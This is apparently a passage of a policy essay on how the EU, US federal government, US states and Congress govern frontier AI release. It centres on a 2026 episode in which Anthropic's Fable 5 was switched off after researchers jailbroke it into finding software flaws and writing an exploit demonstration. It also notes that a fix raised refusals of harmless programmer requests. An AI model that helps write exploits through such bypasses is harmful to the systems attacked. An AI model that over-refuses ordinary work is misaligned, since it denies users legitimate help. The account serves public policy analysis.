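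Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has had the power to check such judgments. Its AI Office can demand documents and access to a model, and can evaluate the model directly or through independent experts. If an evaluation raises serious and substantiated concern about a systemic risk, the Commission can require the company to reduce the risk. It can also restrict, withdraw or recall a model, and fine a company up to 3 percent of its worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher.

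For frontier models, then, the Act is a weak form of precaution with a duty to produce evidence. Its main weakness is that officials may see worrying evidence only after a model is released. Outside evaluators may see too little. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, points out that the code asks companies to give evaluators "appropriate access" without defining it, and that companies are reluctant to open their models to the AI Office because it is a regulator.

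### Washington's rules on paper

American federal law has no general requirement to prove that an AI model is safe. For much of the past year, the White House has tried to stop the states from creating one. In December 2025 President Trump ordered the attorney general to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and made states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for some federal broadband money. In March 2026 the White House asked Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard". In July the Federal Trade Commission proposed a statement that federal law implicitly overrides state laws that conflict with it, such as Colorado's AI Act.

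None of these measures is a statute. In Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026), Alan Butler, who runs the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), argues that neither the president nor the commission, acting alone, can displace state law. If they could, and Congress passed nothing in its place, permissionless innovation would become the default.

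*Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), the order that Trump signed on 2 June 2026, is more ambiguous. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models count as "covered frontier models", using a classified test of their ability to attack computer networks. A developer may then give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before sharing it with other trusted partners. The developer may also help officials choose those partners. The order expressly does not authorise "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement".

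The order as written leaves permissionless innovation in place, because a developer can decline to take part in the review and release its model without penalty under the order. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that the review will have gaps if major developers decline, officials define covered models narrowly, or the review is too short to find the risks.

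Officials finished the detailed framework in August but did not publish it, and in mid-October Conner still listed as open questions which models it covers and who may read it. Semafor's *The White House maintains a little obscurity for AI security* partly defends the secrecy. It argues that nobody can yet certify a model as safe, so there is little to publish as a test, and that the real purpose is to give the government early warning of what is coming. If so, the framework is closer to confidential reporting than to licensing. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) calls the framework voluntary "in name only", and the events of June are the best evidence for that view.

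### Nineteen days without Fable 5

Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June, a week after the order. On the same day it released Mythos 5, which was the same underlying model with fewer safeguards and so went only to selected partners for defensive work. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the American government, AISI and private testers had spent thousands of hours before the launch trying to get past Fable's safeguards, and none had found a universal jailbreak, a technique that unlocks many kinds of forbidden help.

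Researchers at Amazon then found a narrower technique that got Fable to identify several software flaws and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit the flaw. Officials tried and failed to persuade Anthropic to pause the release, according to an Axios report cited in Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear*. The Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets for* (2026) quotes one official who later described export controls as "a last resort after begging them for hours".

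The Commerce Department's letter reached Anthropic at 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June. It barred all foreign nationals from both models, including Anthropic's own foreign employees, and reportedly gave the company as little as 90 minutes to comply. Officials did not describe the danger in the letter. Anthropic could not tell who was foreign, so it switched both models off worldwide.

From that evening, Anthropic faced the conditions of the strong form of the precautionary principle. It needed permission, it had to produce the evidence, and its models would stay off until the evidence satisfied officials, though nobody had told it what evidence would be enough. Anthropic complained that every safeguard in the industry is vulnerable to some narrow jailbreak, so a rule against such vulnerabilities would stop nearly all new releases. That rule would be as impossible to meet as Blackwelder's demand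 for certainty. Officials settled for less. Anthropic trained an extra filter that blocked the reported technique in over 99 percent of cases but also led to more refusals of harmless requests from programmers.

The shutdown probably prevented little harm. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that several less capable models found the same flaws, and that every model the company tested, including one of its smallest, could write the same demonstration. Measured by marginal risk, the technique added almost nothing to what attackers already had. Anthropic has a stake in this conclusion, but over 100 cybersecurity leaders made the same point in an open letter, and officials never published evidence against it. Officials may have been unsure on the Friday evening, and a pause of a few days to compare Fable with older models would have been easy to defend, but the comparison took more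 than two weeks, which is harder to justify.

The legal basis was also doubtful. American export law covers technology sent abroad and technology "released" to a foreigner inside the country. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* argues that a user who gets an answer from the model never sees its weights or code, so Anthropic has arguably released nothing. Commerce could reply that foreign companies can copy a model's abilities by collecting enough of its answers. But the ban on releases to foreigners inside the country does not cover finished software, even though skilled engineers can sometimes work out the source code from it. Legion, a legal technology company with staff in Canada, sued on 23 June, and Commerce lifted the controls a week later.

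On 26 June officials let a set of American organisations use Mythos 5 again, and on 30 June they lifted the controls on both models. Fable returned the next day, 19 days after the shutdown. Ghaffary and Eastland report in *US govt lifts export restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5 AI model* that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick set out Anthropic's commitments in a letter. The company had pledged to address security risks in the models and to work with the government on "protocols and standards" for future ones. According to the Atlantic Council, it had also agreed to report malicious activity and to restrict Mythos 5 to approved American organisations. Anthropic separately promised officials earlier access to its most capable models and computing power for testing them.

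Lutnick wrote on social media that his office had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve" Fable 5 (NDTV Profit, 2026). Four weeks earlier, the president had signed an order disclaiming any power of approval.

OpenAI's next release, GPT-5.6, went more smoothly. On 26 June the company offered the model to a small group of partners at the government's request and shared their names with officials. The Next Web (2026), citing Bloomberg, reported that the government approved access customer by customer. General release followed about two weeks later. OpenAI had agreed without a formal order, but a rival had just lost its newest products for refusing a similar request.

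This case resembles that of the developer with the inconclusive test. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) reports that the model found flaws in two web browsers and some of the building blocks of an attack, but did not assemble a complete attack under the conditions tested. OpenAI said it phased the release partly because it was unsure what the model might do with other tools. It added that this kind of government process should not become "the long-term default", because it keeps the best tools from people who need them, including defenders. Two weeks is a modest delay for resolving that kind of doubt, if the testers use the time. Outsiders cannot tell whether they did, because officials published neither their reasons nor their results.

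### Who holds the discretion

Opponents of licensing argue that officials can refuse a licence for reasons unrelated to safety, so companies will learn to keep them happy. The Fable case gives this argument a good deal of support. Anthropic was already suing the Pentagon, which had declared the company a supply-chain risk in March after a dispute over military uses of its models. Transformer found it hard to tell whether officials had acted out of concern for safety or to crush a company they disliked. Such motives are hard to tell apart when officials don't have to give reasons.

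Discretion also changes how companies behave. The law firm HSF Kramer (2026) concluded that cooperating with the government may work better than suing it. That may be sound advice for a client, but it means that courts seldom get to rule on the limits of the power. Small developers have less to bargain with. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) points out that only big companies have read the August framework, and that officials largely left out open-source developers. In August, *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* (De Mooy, 2026) counted roughly 100 organisations with early access to restricted models and found no published criteria for joining them.

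There was no licensing law in June, and Just Security argues that the president couldn't lawfully have created one without authority from Congress. Officials used the discretion that export law gave them, so opposing a licensing statute did not protect Anthropic. The case is an argument against letting officials act without published standards, which a statute could supply.

The Atlantic Council proposes that Congress require public criteria, a written finding of broad and continuing harm, and a right of appeal. Congressional committees would receive the finding within 48 hours, and an emergency order would lapse after 30 days unless officials produced new evidence. The time limit wouldn't have brought Fable back sooner, because the shutdown lasted only 19 days. The written finding would have mattered more, because Anthropic could have answered it publicly with its comparison with older models.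 De Mooy would make release the default when a review's deadline passes, as under the American drug law of 1938. She also wants rules on when the review period starts and when officials may extend it, which would have made it harder for Kelsey to keep restarting it.

A law that requires approval before release doesn't have to put the burden of proof on the applicant. In 1965 the US Supreme Court considered a Maryland law that required exhibitors to submit films to a board of censors. The court allowed states to review films in advance, but only if the censor had to prove that a film was unprotected and a judge could decide quickly. Whether AI models have similar constitutional protection is unsettled, but Congress could apply the same two conditions to AI anyway. This would be risky where the developer holds most of the evidence, so Congress would need to give officials access to the model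 first.

If a new statute left the existing export power in place, officials who found the statute inconvenient might send another export letter instead. Congress could address this by making the statute the only way to restrict a model already on sale, a limit that courts could enforce. The present law does not restrain an administration willing to ignore courts, and the new one might not either.

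Defenders of a gate reply that without one, the same discretion rests with a few companies. Transformer argues that private companies should not decide what risks society bears. Some of those companies agree in principle. Rozenshtein, a law professor, quotes an essay by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who wants the government to be able to block models with unacceptable risks, with protection against political favouritism. Companies already act as gatekeepers. Anthropic chose who could use Mythos to protect their systems, and a hospital it left out had no published criteria to meet and nowhere to appeal. RUSI makes the same complaint about AI companies' access schemes generally.

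This reply is right that removing the government doesn't remove discretion, but a company's discretion and an official's aren't equally dangerous. A company controls only its own models, so a hospital that Anthropic turns away can try OpenAI, while an official can stop it from using either. Competition doesn't protect the patients of a hospital under attack, though, because they never chose the company whose model the attacker used. Companies are also tempted to permit too much because they bear only part of the harm, while officials are tempted to restrict too much because voters notice disasters more than missing products.

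Opponents of licensing draw too broad a conclusion from the Fable case. It supports preferring a company's judgment to that of an official who can withdraw a model in secret, on an unstated standard. But an official who must give reasons to a court may well judge better than the company, at least about harms to third parties.

### The states settle on disclosure

California nearly adopted a stricter rule in 2024. SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed, would have let developers train and release the largest models without a licence, unless a model posed an unreasonable risk of causing or enabling critical harm, in which case they could not have released it. Critical harm included mass casualties and at least $500 million of damage from a cyberattack on critical infrastructure. A developer whose safety test was inconclusive would have had to decide whether its doubt amounted to an unreasonable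 risk, and the attorney general could have sued if it decided wrongly.

SB 53, which Newsom signed a year later, drops that prohibition. Large developers must publish how they assess and limit catastrophic risks, publish a report with each new frontier model and tell the state about critical safety incidents, usually within 15 days. New York's legislature also first passed a bill that would have forbidden releasing models that posed an unreasonable risk, but the final law, the RAISE Act, relies on published safety plans and incident reports within 72 hours. It takes effect in January 2027. Illinois's law adds independent audits of developers' claims.

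Under these laws a developer can release a model without permission, even if a test is inconclusive, but it would have to publish a summary of its assessment of catastrophic risks. The penalties are small. California's maximum of $1 million per violation is 0.01 percent of revenue for a company that takes in $10 billion a year, compared with a maximum of 3 percent under the EU's Act. A company of that size would comply mainly to protect its reputation, or because the summary might be used against it in a lawsuit.

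Colorado regulated uses of AI instead of frontier models, and it has retreated furthest. Its 2024 act required developers and users of AI in decisions about jobs, loans and housing to take reasonable care against discrimination, and most employers would have had to assess the impact of a hiring tool. Elon Musk's xAI sued, and the Justice Department joined the case, as the law firm Pillsbury (2026) notes. In May 2026, before any court had ruled, Governor Jared Polis signed a replacement based on notifying people. EPIC said the new version removed "many important safety and testing requirements". An older applicant may now learn that a program helped to reject her without learning whether it is biased.

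The industry's main objection to state laws is that there are too many. The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a trade group, counted 1,134 state AI bills in 2025, of which 131 passed. Its chief economist estimated that overriding state AI laws would improve the federal budget by about $600 billion through 2035. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026), about $561 billion of that is extra tax revenue from faster adoption of AI, and the figure rests on the group's own assumptions. Complying with many different rules certainly has a cost, especially for small firms, but this estimate is little help in measuring it.

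### Congress and the power to block

Congress could decide who may block a model and whether states may impose stricter rules. In September, Senate negotiators discussed a duty of care that would require developers of the most advanced models to design them with the aim of preventing catastrophic risks. Reuters reported that the negotiators also wanted to stop states from enforcing their own laws on some of the same risks and to let the government block unsafe models, a decision that could be challenged in federal court. Three days later, it reported that the commerce secretary might be able to demand evidence of reasonable precautions and send auditors to test products, though Reuters couldn't determine what would count as "reasonable".

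The proposal would move the law further towards precaution than anything the states have passed, but it would still be a long way from the strong form. Its settings can be compared with those of the other regimes as they would apply to the developer with the inconclusive test:

| Regime | Permission to start | Who must produce evidence | Standard | If the doubt remains |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
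| EU AI Act, with the code of practice | The developer may release after its own assessment | The developer | Risks acceptable by the developer's own criteria | Release can go ahead, and the Commission may investigate |
| June 2 order, as written | The developer may release without asking | Nobody, unless the developer volunteers | Classified | Release goes ahead |
| Fable 5 directive | The developer needs a licence to serve foreigners | The developer | Unstated | The model stays off |
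| California and New York | The developer may release if it publishes its safety plans and reports | The developer | The developer's own published plan | Release goes ahead |
| Senate proposal | The developer may release unless the government blocks it | The developer, on request | Reasonable precautions | Undecided |

The last entry matters most. If the government has to prove in court that a model is unsafe before it can block the release, the inconclusive test will usually favour the developer. If the government only has to show that the developer didn't take reasonable precautions, the developer might lose the case just for skipping the second test.

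Opponents blocked a separate bill that would have given the government access to models for 45 days before release. Forty-five days would allow a more thorough evaluation than the 30 days in the June order, but officials who found a danger would still need authority to act on it.

The leading bill in the House, the FRONTIER Act, is mainly about disclosure. Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced it in July to cover developers that train models with more than 10²⁶ calculations. The original bill would have set a ceiling by barring states from imposing new duties on these developers for risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. On 19 November Trahan published an outline that turned the ceiling into a floor, so that stricter state laws would survive. If the federal deadline for reporting an incident were seven days, for example, New York's 72-hour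 deadline would still apply, but California's 15-day deadline would not. Whole laws are harder to compare, because a state that requires audits but allows slow reports is stricter in one respect and laxer in another. Somebody would have to decide which laws count as more protective.

*November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026), citing Politico, adds that the new version would require disclosure and audits when developers use AI to build new models with little human involvement. Obernolte had not agreed to the changes. Trahan may not need his support in the House, where Democrats won at least 259 seats to the Republicans' 173 in November. Democrats also won the Senate, 56 to 44.

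Those majorities let Democrats set the agenda but not pass most laws alone. Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate to overcome a filibuster, so Democrats would need four Republicans. Trump said in September that existing powers were adequate, which suggests he might veto new rules. Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of each chamber, so if every member voted, Democrats would need at least 11 Republican senators and up to 31 Republicans in the House. A bill that left the states free to go further would probably have trouble winning that many Republican votes, and one that overrode state laws could lose Democratic votes.

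Until Congress acts, federal policy depends largely on what companies agree to. On 3 December administration officials met representatives of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX to set dates under a voluntary accord. According to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026), each company is to hire an external auditor by the end of the year and adopt minimum standards for internal controls by the end of January. A committee of its board will "aim" to review compliance by the same date. An auditor could find the inconclusive test and tell the board, but the milestones announced that day don't require the company to do anything about it.
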